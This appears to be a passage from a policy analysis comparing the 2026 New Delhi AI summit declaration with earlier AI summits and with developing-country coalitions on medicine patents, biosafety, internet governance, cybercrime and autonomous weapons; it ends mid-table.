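| Summit | Endorsed by | References to AI safety | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | Russia |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 | China, India, Russia |
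| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund | 0 | None of the above countries |

The Seoul row covers only the leaders' declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement the next day, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024).

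The word "safety" seems to have disappeared during the drafting of the New Delhi declaration. The working group on safe and trusted AI proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared library of testing tools for developing countries, but the final text has a "Trusted AI Commons" under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". A plausible reason is that India wanted the United States to endorse the declaration. The US had refused to endorse the Paris statement and had removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

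### What the declaration says

The declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". The closest it comes to discussing AI safety is a sentence in which governments noted that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important". That sentence resembles one in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks of frontier models and how to address them.

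"Security" can cover hacking and perhaps other misuse, but not obviously a model that escapes human control. The Bletchley text also gives the developers of frontier models "a particularly strong responsibility" for making those models safe. The New Delhi text has no equivalent and instead recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

The declaration leaves out the narrow meaning of safety and most of the broad one. It covers energy use and retraining for workers but not bias, privacy or human rights, all of which are in the Bletchley text. Rai writes that governments made shared commitments to "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", but the word "safe" isn't in the declaration.

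The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the summit's declaration and describes nearly everything the summit produced. That includes a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes access to computing and other basic resources, and a Global AI Impact Commons, a catalogue of AI projects that other countries could copy. The governments mostly "take note" of these, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a document without committing to follow it.

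### Who endorsed it

News reports give different totals because some governments joined late. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala did so after the summit, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The foreign ministry's list has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Sorted by UN regional group, the countries look like this:

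| UN regional group | Members | Endorsed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 12 | 22% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 24 | 44% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 13 | 39% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 16 | 70% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 25 | 86% |

Of the 141 members of the top three groups, 49 endorsed the declaration. That is about twice the 24 that had joined any of the seven earlier initiatives in the UN Advisory Body's count, so India widened participation. But European countries were still far more likely to endorse the declaration than African ones. Nigeria, which had backed the Bletchley text, is not on the list of endorsers. South Africa, Pakistan and Argentina are also absent, as is the African Union Commission, which had endorsed the Paris statement.

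The list also includes Iran and Israel, Russia and Ukraine, and China and the United States. A text that all of them can endorse in the same month is unlikely to require much of any of them.

### What the companies promised

Thirteen AI developers signed a separate document, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names eleven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and India's Sarvam AI. None of the eleven is Chinese, although Chinese companies make most of the leading open models.

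The companies promised that by the next summit they would publish anonymised figures on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and skills. They also promised to test models better in different languages and cultural settings, especially neglected ones. At Seoul, by contrast, sixteen companies had made promises about severe risks. The signatories are supposed to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process framework, which the South Centre notes is itself voluntary.

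In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the language promise the first of its kind but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. A company could translate an American health test into Hindi and report that it had tested the model in Hindi, even though the test might contain little about tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. They want local health workers and other experts to help design the tests, outsiders to run some of the tests, and companies to publish the results regularly.

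There has been some follow-up. During the summit, Anthropic announced evaluations with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, three organisations that work in India. In July the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which cites the New Delhi commitments (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). According to the brief, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's 7,000 or more languages.

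The Forum recommends full testing in a few priority languages, basic testing in more, and a minimum level of safety in the rest. It also recommends that native speakers write the tests. It says developers should check AI graders separately in each language, and cites the ten-language test that Singapore led to support this.

This is advice to developers, and the brief reports no company's results. But it takes a promise that India had presented as a matter of inclusion and applies it to the most severe risks. The Forum adds that the same answer may be more dangerous in a country with weak controls on biological materials, a difference that a tester in California may not think to check.

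### Pax Silica

On 20 February, during the summit, India signed the Pax Silica declaration. The US State Department had launched this initiative in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure among friendly countries and reduce their dependence on China. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, writes that India's accession was not a complete surprise but came sooner than expected. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, thinks joining helped repair India's technology ties with the US after a turbulent 2025.

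India and the US also announced an AI Opportunity Partnership. According to The Asia Group, both sides pledged to regulate in ways that put growth ahead of restriction. The pledge may matter more for safety than the supply-chain declaration, because a government that has promised Washington light regulation will find it harder to lead a campaign for strict testing of American models.

India's supporters can argue that a country inside Pax Silica is better placed to speak up for countries outside it. An expert quoted in Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026) said membership gave India a chance to help shape the global AI order. The Asia Group reads India's decision to join as hedging, since India has separate mineral deals with Argentina, Chile and Zambia.

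The benefits so far have been uneven, even for India. Membership in Pax Silica did not exempt it from the June order on Anthropic's strongest models. India is not among the five countries in the November rule on chip licences, and its membership may have helped with that, though this is a guess.

Signing probably made India more influential in Washington and less convincing as a spokesman for developing countries. Many of them want to buy from both China and the United States, and their main bloc at the UN includes China. India can still speak for them on languages or the cost of computing, where its interests overlap with theirs, but it now has a reason to seek an exception to export controls for itself.

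### Agenda, wording and conduct

India set the summit's agenda. Singh and colleagues think the focus on developing countries' priorities "will be difficult to walk back", and the South Centre says the summit showed how to put those priorities at the centre of the discussion. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called at the summit for a $3 billion fund for AI in developing countries. But DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) notes that AI safety was not a core theme. India therefore led on access to AI while frontier risk received less attention. To lead on narrow safety, a host would have needed to keep the subject on the agenda.

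The agreement on wording is less impressive than it looks because the endorsers gave up little. The United States told the summit that it strongly disagreed with any mechanism for governing AI globally, so endorsing the declaration did not require it to change its position. Britain had turned down the Paris statement partly because it wanted more clarity on global governance, yet it accepted a New Delhi text that contains very little on the subject. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which comes closest to what poorer countries had been asking for.

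India could have sought a tougher declaration with fewer signatories. Only ten countries backed the Seoul declaration, but it helped create the network of safety institutes. A similarly small group of developing countries might have agreed to test chatbots in their own languages before ministries bought them. India would have had fewer endorsements to announce, but other governments would have had a specific commitment to copy.

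Critics also complain that nothing from New Delhi is enforceable. Nothing from Bletchley was either, but Britain had a team ready to test the companies' models. India's institute still lacked a formal constitution in October, so it was poorly placed to check whether companies were keeping the language promise.

The summit's supporters also point to investment. Singh and colleagues credit the summit with more than $200 billion in investment announcements. Two Indian groups account for all of that, with Reliance pledging $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. The Asia Group notes that Microsoft emphasised spending it had already committed and that Google repeated an earlier $15 billion plan. The investment may be very good for India, but it doesn't show whether anyone's models became safer.

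The Impact Commons catalogue could change what governments do if they use it. It describes what each project cost and needed. One entry covers Adalat AI's work in Indian courts, which African countries are now trying out. Carnegie India advised the working group that created the catalogue, so its scholars are not neutral judges of it, but their suggestion to include projects that failed or harmed people is useful. A ministry about to buy a system for scoring children or patients would learn more from those cases.

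### What Switzerland has kept

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all" and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Switzerland has kept New Delhi's emphasis on trust and on sharing the benefits of AI. It has also brought back the word "safe", but applies it to how people use AI, not how companies develop it.

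A Swiss minister said in July that Switzerland would stress, among other questions, participation by everyone, including developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Officials also wanted to highlight international law and fundamental rights, which the New Delhi declaration leaves out, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). So developing countries' access to AI remains at least a stated aim under the new host. The United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028 according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026), may also be sympathetic to that aim.

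The August announcement mentions neither the Impact Commons nor the companies' promises. The usage figures are due by the Geneva summit, and the Swiss could put them on the programme, along with a request for test results in each language.

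## What developing-country coalitions won on medicines patents and biosafety

The New Delhi declaration required very little of its endorsers. Developing countries have won firmer wording on medicines and genetically modified crops, even though companies in rich countries dominated both industries. Abungu and colleagues cite the medicines campaign as a reason to expect similar influence over AI.

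### How drug patents became a health issue

The TRIPS Agreement, a 1994 World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, sets minimum standards for patents, including patents on medicines. It also allows a government to issue a compulsory licence, which lets someone else make a patented drug without the patent owner's consent, as long as the owner is paid. Developing countries had this right in the 1990s, but they risked lawsuits and trade sanctions if they used it.

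South Africa passed a law in 1997 to promote generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of brand-name drugs, and to import patented drugs from countries where they cost less. About 40 drug companies sued the government in February 1998, according to *TRIPS, Pharmaceutical Patents and Access to Essential Medicines* ('t Hoen, 2003). The United States withheld trade benefits, and the European Commission also pressed South Africa to repeal the law.

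AIDS activists turned this into a scandal. They confronted Al Gore at his presidential campaign rallies and accused him of killing babies in Africa. The US government changed its policy at the end of 1999, and the companies dropped the case in April 2001. The companies' legal position was also weak, because the most disputed part of the law came from a draft by experts at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright.

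Brazil offered AIDS drugs to everyone who needed them, and AIDS deaths there fell by more than half between 1996 and 1999. It made some of the drugs itself and bargained down the price of others by threatening to issue compulsory licences. In February 2001 the US brought a WTO case against part of Brazil's patent law. Campaigners feared the case would harm the AIDS programme, and the US withdrew it that June.

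India's main contribution was its drug industry. India did not have to grant patents on drug compounds until 2005, so its companies could legally make cheap versions of AIDS medicines, as Medicines Law & Policy's *World Trade Organization Members Embark on Review of the TRIPS Agreement* explains. A threat to override a patent is credible only if another manufacturer can make the drug, and the developing-country coalition had such manufacturers in its own member countries.

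The drug companies had described copying as theft. Campaigners talked instead about patients' access to treatment, which Drahos (2008) calls a counterframe in *Does Dialogue Make a Difference?* Médecins Sans Frontières and two other groups held the first international meeting on compulsory licences for AIDS drugs in March 1999. Later that year they brought 350 people from 50 countries to Amsterdam, where they drew up detailed requests for the WTO. Such groups also gave developing countries' delegations analysis and proposals, according to Odell in *Negotiating Trade*.

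### From an African proposal to the Doha Declaration

In April 2001 the African Group, made up of the WTO's African members, called for a special session on patents and medicines. Zimbabwe's representative said the WTO "cannot afford to ignore" an issue that had aroused so much public interest (Capdevila, 2001, *Africa Presses WTO on Drug Patents*). The Boston University Global Development Policy Center (2025) traces the group's demand for clearer rules to the pressure on South Africa.

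The WTO's council on TRIPS held the session in June. In September the African Group and 19 other countries presented a full draft declaration. The United States, Japan, Switzerland, Australia and Canada circulated a rival draft that would have allowed flexibility under the treaty only in crises and emergencies. Two weeks before ministers met in Doha, Qatar, the WTO's *Draft Declaration on Intellectual Property* (2001) still had two alternatives in its title, "Access to Medicines" and "Public Health".

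The ministers argued about the subject for three days in November. Brazil and the United States did most of the bargaining over the key sentence.

| Version | Wording on health |
|---|---|
| Developing countries | Nothing in TRIPS "shall prevent" measures to protect public health |
| The US, Japan, Switzerland and others | Members can use the treaty's flexibility to address "public health crises" |
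| Adopted | TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" measures to protect public health |

Some rich countries thought "shall" would create a new rule that overrode the rest of the treaty. The final wording, "does not and should not", presents the same idea as an interpretation of what governments had already agreed. This gives a government a good argument in a dispute but no clear exemption. *WTO Declaration on TRIPS and Health*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quotes activists who complained that rich countries had "crippled the legally binding language" that most members wanted. Rich countries had also wanted a sentence confirming that the declaration changed nobody's rights or obligations, but 't Hoen notes that the final version does not include it.

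The WTO's *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001) also confirms that each government may choose its own grounds for issuing compulsory licences and decide what counts as a national emergency. It gave the poorest countries until 2016 to introduce patents on medicines, ten years longer than before, and WTO members later extended this to 2033.

Odell and Sell (2006), in *Reframing the issue*, call the result surprising for a coalition "lacking obvious power". Asking for something fairly modest helped. Shadlen (2004), in *Patents and pills, power and procedure*, says developing countries couldn't revise the substance of TRIPS, so they tried to clarify it. Staying together also helped. The Africa-led bloc had more than 80 members, a majority of the WTO. Before Doha, the United States had offered extra time to the poorest countries and a pause in legal disputes to the rest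 of sub-Saharan Africa. Critics saw this as an attempt to split the bloc, which accepted the extra time and rejected the pause.

Luck also played a part. Weeks before the meeting, somebody had mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists. The United States and Canada feared a shortage of the antibiotic Cipro and said they were willing to set aside Bayer's patent on it. That made it hard for them to argue that AIDS was not enough of an emergency for African governments to do the same.

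### What governments did with the Declaration

Governments used the rights they had confirmed at Doha. 't Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues (2018), in *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities*, found 176 cases in 89 countries between 2001 and 2016 in which governments used these rights or considered using them. Governments went ahead in 152 of these cases. More than three-quarters of all the cases concerned HIV and related diseases.

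In 2007, for example, Brazil issued a compulsory licence for the AIDS drug efavirenz and bought generic versions from India at less than a third of the price charged by Merck, the patent owner. Medicines Law & Policy says the Declaration contributed to a worldwide market for generic AIDS drugs. Donors also contributed, as they began paying for treatment on a large scale in those years.

Many governments still hold back from using their rights. Third World Network, a campaigning organisation, quotes a UN panel that blamed a lack of capacity and "undue political and economic pressure from states and corporations". *Access to Medicines and Intellectual Property* (2026) argues that African countries can use their rights effectively only if they put them into national law, which is often weak. Rich countries could also still seek stricter patent rules outside the WTO, which campaigners were already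 calling "TRIPS plus" in 2003.

### The export system

The Doha ministers left one problem unsolved. Compulsory licences were of little use to countries with no drug factories, because a factory abroad producing under such a licence had to supply mainly its own home market. The ministers asked for a solution by the end of 2002. The WTO agreed on one in August 2003, and it became a permanent part of the treaty in 2017.

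The procedure, as the WTO's *Annual Report on Notifications and Other Information Flows* (2026) describes it, works like this:

1. The importing government tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much. Unless it is one of the poorest countries, it also explains why it can't make the drug itself.
2. If the drug has a patent in that country, the government issues a compulsory licence.
3. The exporting government issues a licence of its own and sends the WTO the details and conditions.
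4. Before shipment, a public website gives the quantities, the destination and the features that distinguish the product from the original.

The Canadian company Apotex applied to use the system in December 2005 and got approval in June 2006, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Efficacy of TRIPS Public Health Amendment in Question at WTO* (2010). Rwanda emerged as its customer only in July 2007. Two shipments of AIDS medicine followed, in 2008 and 2009, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WTO Members to Consider Review of TRIPS Public Health Amendment* (2010), so the first left more than two years after Apotex applied.

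Igbokwe and Tosato (2023) count this as the system's only success. Bolivia tried to use it in May 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Canada did not respond to its request, according to Knowledge Ecology International (2023), which campaigns on patents. That same month, Antigua and Barbuda told the WTO that it intended to use the system, but by the end of 2025 it had not asked for a particular product. The South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) calls the system "practically unused" and notes that 25 WTO members had not accepted the amendment that made it permanent.

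At a WTO meeting in 2010, Canada, the European Union, the United States and others replied that rare use didn't prove the system unworkable, because countries had other ways to get medicines. Brazil's purchase of efavirenz supports their argument, since the drug had no patent in India and Brazil could order it from there. But this option has narrowed because India has had to grant patents on newer drugs since 2005. The export system also gives a generic company little reason to take part, because the company has to wait for two governments and may then get only one small order from a country that can't pay much.

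### The COVID-19 waiver

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend much of TRIPS for products used against COVID-19. *Negotiation of new international health law on intellectual property* explains that such a waiver lifts a government's treaty obligations, so the government can change its own law without breaking WTO rules. The waiver doesn't itself cancel any patents.

More than 100 countries supported the proposal, according to *Barriers to COVID-19 Health Products in Low-and Middle-Income Countries*. China supported it but did not co-sponsor it. The United States, the EU, Britain, Switzerland and Japan were among the opponents, though the Biden administration later supported a waiver covering only vaccines. India and South Africa revised their text to propose a waiver lasting at least three years, but members still couldn't agree on what it should cover. India, South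 Africa, the EU and the United States then worked out a compromise, and on 17 June 2022 ministers adopted a decision based on those talks.

| | India and South Africa's proposal, October 2020 | WTO decision, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Anything to prevent, contain or treat COVID-19 | Vaccines |
| Rights affected | Patents, copyright, industrial designs and undisclosed information such as trade secrets | Mainly patents, with a clarification on clinical trial data |
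| Main change | Governments could stop enforcing these rights | Governments could let companies export more of the vaccines made under compulsory licences |
| Duration | Until most of the world was immune | Five years |

Godt (2022) stresses in *Times of Change* that this is not the patent waiver the two countries had applied for. Much of it repeats rights that governments already had. Even some of the countries behind the compromise seemed unhappy with it. In Green (2022), *Can a 'watered-down' TRIPS waiver still matter?*, a South African activist says her government denied agreeing to the circulating text.

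The decision requires governments to tell the WTO about any measures they take under it, but the WTO's annual report lists no government that had done so by the end of 2025. Members missed a December 2022 deadline to decide whether to extend the decision to tests and treatments, Geneva Health Files reported. Later attempts also failed, according to *States, global power and access to medicines*.

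The result was weaker than at Doha even though the coalition was larger. WTO rules allow three-quarters of the members (123 of 164) to approve a waiver, but in practice members decide by consensus, which gave each opponent a veto. The demand was also much bigger, because India and South Africa wanted to suspend whole sections of the treaty, while the Doha coalition had mostly defended rights already in it.

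They had less practical leverage too. A chemist can often work out how to copy a pill, but making an mRNA vaccine takes equipment, trained staff and know-how that a patent doesn't fully disclose. Overriding the patent doesn't make the company provide any of these. The worst vaccine shortage was also over by June 2022, so the right to make more was less useful than it would have been in 2020.

### Consent and precaution for modified crops

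The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety regulates trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds, grain and fish. Governments negotiated it in the late 1990s under the UN's biodiversity convention. Most developing countries formed the Like-Minded Group, whose main spokesman was the Ethiopian scientist Tewolde Egziabher. Its members wanted exporters to get the importing government's consent before shipping a modified organism. They also wanted the right to refuse one while scientists were still unsure about its risks.

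The main exporters, Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States, organised as the Miami Group. Three of the six were developing countries that sold a lot of grain, so the dispute wasn't simply between North and South. Talks in Cartagena, Colombia, collapsed in February 1999, largely because the Miami Group resisted rules on bulk grain. Governments reached agreement in Montreal in January 2000.

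The Like-Minded Group had more leverage than in most trade talks, because its members were future customers and could stop a shipment of seed at the port without asking the company that developed it. The European Union also wanted precaution, since many European shoppers were refusing modified food, and this left the Miami Group fairly isolated. The failure of the WTO's Seattle meeting in December 1999 probably made governments more anxious to avoid another collapse.

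Under the Protocol, the exporter must notify the importing country before the first shipment of a modified organism meant for release into the environment there, such as seed for planting. The importing government normally has 270 days to decide, and its silence does not count as consent. It must base its decision on a risk assessment, which it can require the exporter to carry out or pay for. It can refuse the import even without scientific certainty about the possible harm.

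The exporters won an important exception to the consent procedure for grain meant for food, animal feed or processing, which makes up most of the trade. A government that approves such a crop at home must instead tell other countries through a shared database, and they can restrict imports under their own laws. Exporters originally had to state in shipping documents only that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms. Governments also put off deciding who pays for damage, and a separate agreement on that took effect only in 2018.

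More than 170 countries have joined the Protocol, and over 100 received international help to write biosafety rules. How many decisions it changed is less clear. Zambia refused genetically modified American maize as food aid in 2002, a year before the Protocol took effect, so governments could already refuse such crops. The Protocol makes refusal easier to defend and gives officials a procedure to follow. It hasn't stopped genetically modified crops from spreading. Brazil is a member and one of the world's largest growers of them.

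The United States took part in the talks but could not join, because it has never ratified the biodiversity convention. Argentina, Australia and Canada also stayed out. Their absence matters less than it would for most treaties, because an American company selling modified seed in Kenya still has to obey Kenyan law. Members must also keep their trade with non-members consistent with the Protocol's aims.

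But staying outside the Protocol did protect the exporters in trade disputes. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a WTO case against the EU over its delays in approving modified crops. The EU cited the Protocol in its defence, but in 2006 the panel declined to take it into account because some WTO members, including the United States, were not bound by it. A developing country that refuses American seed as a precaution could likewise follow the Protocol and still lose a WTO case.

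### The WIPO Development Agenda

WIPO helps developing countries write their patent laws. In 2003 't Hoen complained that this advice ignored their health needs and encouraged them to go further than TRIPS required. The next year Argentina and Brazil proposed a Development Agenda to make WIPO consider the effects of patents and copyright on poorer countries. Twelve other countries, including Egypt, Kenya and South Africa, backed the proposal as the Friends of Development.

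The developing countries had a majority of WIPO's members on their side, and rich countries wanted their cooperation on a new patent treaty. But they had little financial leverage, because WIPO gets most of its income from fees for international patent applications. In 2007 the members adopted 45 recommendations and created a permanent committee to oversee them. The recommendations call for advice that fits each country's needs and for more attention to the public domain, meaning works and inventions that anyone may use. They changed WIPO's programmes somewhat, but they don't oblige any government to alter its patent law or any company to share its technology.

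### Winning a text and changing conduct

Odell judges a negotiation by comparing the terms of the agreement with the situation beforehand. He deliberately excludes later market effects, which is sensible for studying bargaining. Doha was a great success by this measure, but the measure can't show whether patients in Kigali got any medicine.

Drahos thinks reframing an issue will mostly win "dialogic or negotiating victories". He expects it to work best when there is a major crisis and a worried public, as there was with AIDS. He argues that campaigners also need detailed rules of their own to put in place if they want to change what happens afterwards. He blames the export system's failings on the American and European drug industries' power over those details. The coalition had won the argument about principle but had less influence over the forms and conditions that a company like Apotex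 had to deal with.

Before ministers met in Doha, the United States had reversed its policy on South Africa, the companies had dropped their lawsuit there, and Washington had withdrawn its case against Brazil. Public pressure achieved these changes. The Declaration then made them harder to undo and extended the benefit to countries that had no famous court case.

After the agreements, governments made most use of the rules they could apply without much help. Brazil could license a drug and find a supplier, and an importing country can hold a shipment of seed at its border. The export system depended on a second government and a willing manufacturer, and a COVID-19 vaccine maker needed know-how that no waiver could supply. AI rules may differ in the same way, since a government can set conditions for its own purchases, while testing rights depend on a foreign company.

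## How such coalitions fared on the internet, cybercrime and autonomous weapons

A single government can license a drug or refuse seed, but it can do much less about the internet's address system, records that a foreign company holds, or another country's armed drones. Developing countries have pushed for new rules on all three. In each case, a few powerful states and their companies held the technology, as they do with frontier AI models.

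### Who controls domain names

Every web address has an ending such as .com or .br. Computers use a master list, the root zone file, to find out where to look up the addresses under each ending. In the early 2000s, ICANN, a non-profit in California, checked each request to change this list, the US Commerce Department authorised the change, and VeriSign, an American company, published the new version. No other government had a formal say. In theory the United States could have deleted another country's ending, though it never did.

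At the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in two parts, countries including Brazil, China, Iran and South Africa pressed for an intergovernmental body to take over this oversight. In the first part, in Geneva in December 2003, governments agreed that international management of the internet should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic". They repeated this principle in a 2005 draft published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. They did not agree on who should replace the United States.

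The Secretary-General appointed a working group, which in July 2005 offered four models for internet oversight, ranging from a stronger advisory committee to a new council with real powers. The United States had just announced that it would keep its role. In September the European Union, until then fairly close to the American position, proposed that governments share in oversight. This left the United States isolated for a few weeks, and it lobbied European governments hard.

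Pakistan's ambassador, Masood Khan, chaired the last round of talks. Records of the World Summit on the Information Society show that his committee met seven times in the three days before the second summit opened in Tunis. It had proposals from nine delegations and regional groups for a single section. The compromise, in the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), gave the critics three things:

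- an Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and civil society could discuss policy but not make decisions
- a promise of "enhanced cooperation", so that governments could deal with international internet policy "on an equal footing"
- a statement that countries should not be involved in decisions about another country's national ending.

The statement on national domain endings was a real gain because it addressed countries' fear that their endings could be deleted. The Tunis phrase "enhanced cooperation" had almost no practical content. ITU (2013) explains that it excluded day-to-day technical matters that don't affect public policy. BTW Media's *Enhanced cooperation* adds that no text specified where a government could complain if others denied it an equal footing, and that UN agreements in 2024 and 2025 still didn't create an institution for this purpose. The Doha wording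 on medicines was also a compromise, but health ministers could use it immediately, whereas nobody could use the Tunis phrase without first persuading the United States.

The European Commission (2006) called the outcome a success for the EU, which had suggested the Internet Governance Forum. Developing countries had put internet governance on the agenda, but Europeans proposed much of what was agreed. The forum has at least lasted, and the General Assembly made it permanent in December 2025.

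### The 2012 telecommunications treaty

In December 2012 governments met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telephone traffic. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted it to cover the internet too. Most of their proposals failed, but the final text included articles on network security and spam, which Western governments feared could justify censorship. The conference also adopted a non-binding resolution on governments' role in running the internet. International Telecommunication Union conferences usually avoid votes, but this one voted 77 to 33 for an African-backed sentence on every state's right of access to telecommunications services.

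Of the countries present, 89 signed the treaty and 55 did not. Brazil, China, Nigeria and South Africa signed. India, Kenya, Chile and the Philippines did not, nor did the United States, Japan and most of Europe. The majority had won its vote, but the new treaty didn't bind the countries where most of the big internet companies were based. Those countries continued under the 1988 version, and control of domain names did not change.

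### Brazil's NETmundial meeting

Brazil got further in 2014 with a smaller demand. The year before, Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, had leaked documents showing that the United States had spied on Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, and on its state oil company. Rousseff called off a state visit to Washington and condemned the spying at the UN. In October 2013 she agreed with ICANN's chief executive that Brazil would host a meeting on how to run the internet. ICANN had just joined other technical bodies in calling for its own key functions to become more international.

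NETmundial took place in São Paulo in April 2014. The organisers wrote a draft from 188 submissions. Governments, companies, civil society, and academic and technical experts queued at separate microphones and spoke in turn. The final, non-binding statement endorsed privacy and free expression, used mild language on surveillance, and left net neutrality for later. Russia and Cuba objected to it, and India withheld its support.

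Six weeks before the meeting, the United States announced that it would give up its oversight of the root zone file, and it did so in October 2016. Part of the 2003 demand therefore succeeded after 13 years. But the United States had ruled out any government-led replacement, so governments only advise ICANN, which is still a Californian corporation.

Brazil's share of the credit is hard to judge, because the United States had said as early as 1998 that its role would be temporary, and Snowden's leaks had embarrassed it internationally. Brazil brought the critics together and treated engineers and companies as equals, which made the reform easier for the United States to accept. The episode is good evidence that one developing country can set an agenda and get its wording adopted, but weaker evidence that such a country can change what a great power does, because the United States gave up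 a largely clerical job and kept its ability to spy.

### The cybercrime convention

When police investigating an online fraud need records from a company in another country, they usually have to send a request through both governments, and the reply can take months. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, speeds this up for its members. But developing countries had little part in writing it, and Russia objected to a clause that in some cases lets police obtain data stored abroad without asking the government there.

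Russia proposed a UN treaty instead. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on one. India voted in favour. Many of the countries that voted against were already in the Budapest Convention and thought a second treaty was unnecessary or dangerous. An Algerian diplomat, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki, chaired the negotiating committee. Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* notes that campaigners, academics and companies could contribute if member states approved them. The committee could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, so opponents had a reason to take part and limit the damage.

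The result was much narrower than Russia had wanted. Russia's 2021 draft included offences such as extremism, whereas the final text covers eleven crimes, including hacking, online fraud and child sexual abuse material. The most disputed part goes beyond those eleven and requires governments to help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

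Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several technology companies objected to this. In a country where insulting the president carries five years in prison, the police could use the treaty to ask another government for a critic's messages. That government may refuse if it thinks the purpose is political persecution, but the treaty doesn't oblige it to. Critics also feared that security researchers, who break into systems to find flaws, could be prosecuted. When Azerbaijan signed, it reduced this risk by declaring that unauthorized access would be a crime only if someone bypassed security measures to obtain data or for another dishonest purpose. Countries that don't add such a condition could prosecute researchers who meant no harm.

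Developing countries divided over these safeguards. In August 2024 Iran asked the committee to delete a clause that bars governments from using the treaty to suppress human rights. 23 countries voted for the deletion, including India, Russia and Venezuela, 102 voted against it and 26 abstained. Europe and the other Western countries together have 52 UN members, so at least 50 of the 102 votes to keep the clause came from the developing regions. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote that December.

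In October 2025, Vietnam hosted the signing ceremony for the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, where the treaty gained 72 signatories. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime says many of the countries saw a chance to improve cooperation and build their skills. It expected the 40 ratifications that bring the treaty into force to come fairly soon. By July 2026 there had been three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Qatar rejected three articles, which cover child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. It said they conflicted with Islamic law, its own legislation and its social values.

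Signatures have come in faster. The Dutch Treaty Database logged 17 more between July and late September, including those of India, Indonesia and Canada, bringing the total to 95 with the EU and Palestine. By then, 65 of the 141 UN members in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean had signed (46%), compared with 28 of the other 52 (54%). Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa have signed, but Kenya, Mexico, Argentina and Pakistan have not.

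The United States had not signed either. Much of the evidence police want is on American companies' servers, so the detective in Accra could still wait months for a reply. Developing countries have also kept joining the Budapest Convention, which had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Côte d'Ivoire, Ecuador, Fiji, Papua New Guinea and Rwanda have signed the UN treaty and joined the older one since mid-2024. They seem to want police cooperation from whoever offers it, and they can join both treaties.

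### Three regional declarations on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks a target without human intervention. Since 2014 governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties make decisions by consensus. Many small African and Caribbean states don't belong to the treaty.

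These countries also worked through regional meetings. Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023 and called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty with both bans and regulations. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) issued a declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September, and West African states did the same in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024.

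Austria led the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in late 2023, with Costa Rica and Trinidad and Tobago among the co-sponsors. The Assembly's disarmament committee votes first each year, and the full Assembly confirms the decision a few weeks later.

| Year | For, in committee | For, in the full Assembly | What the resolution added |
|---|---|---|---|
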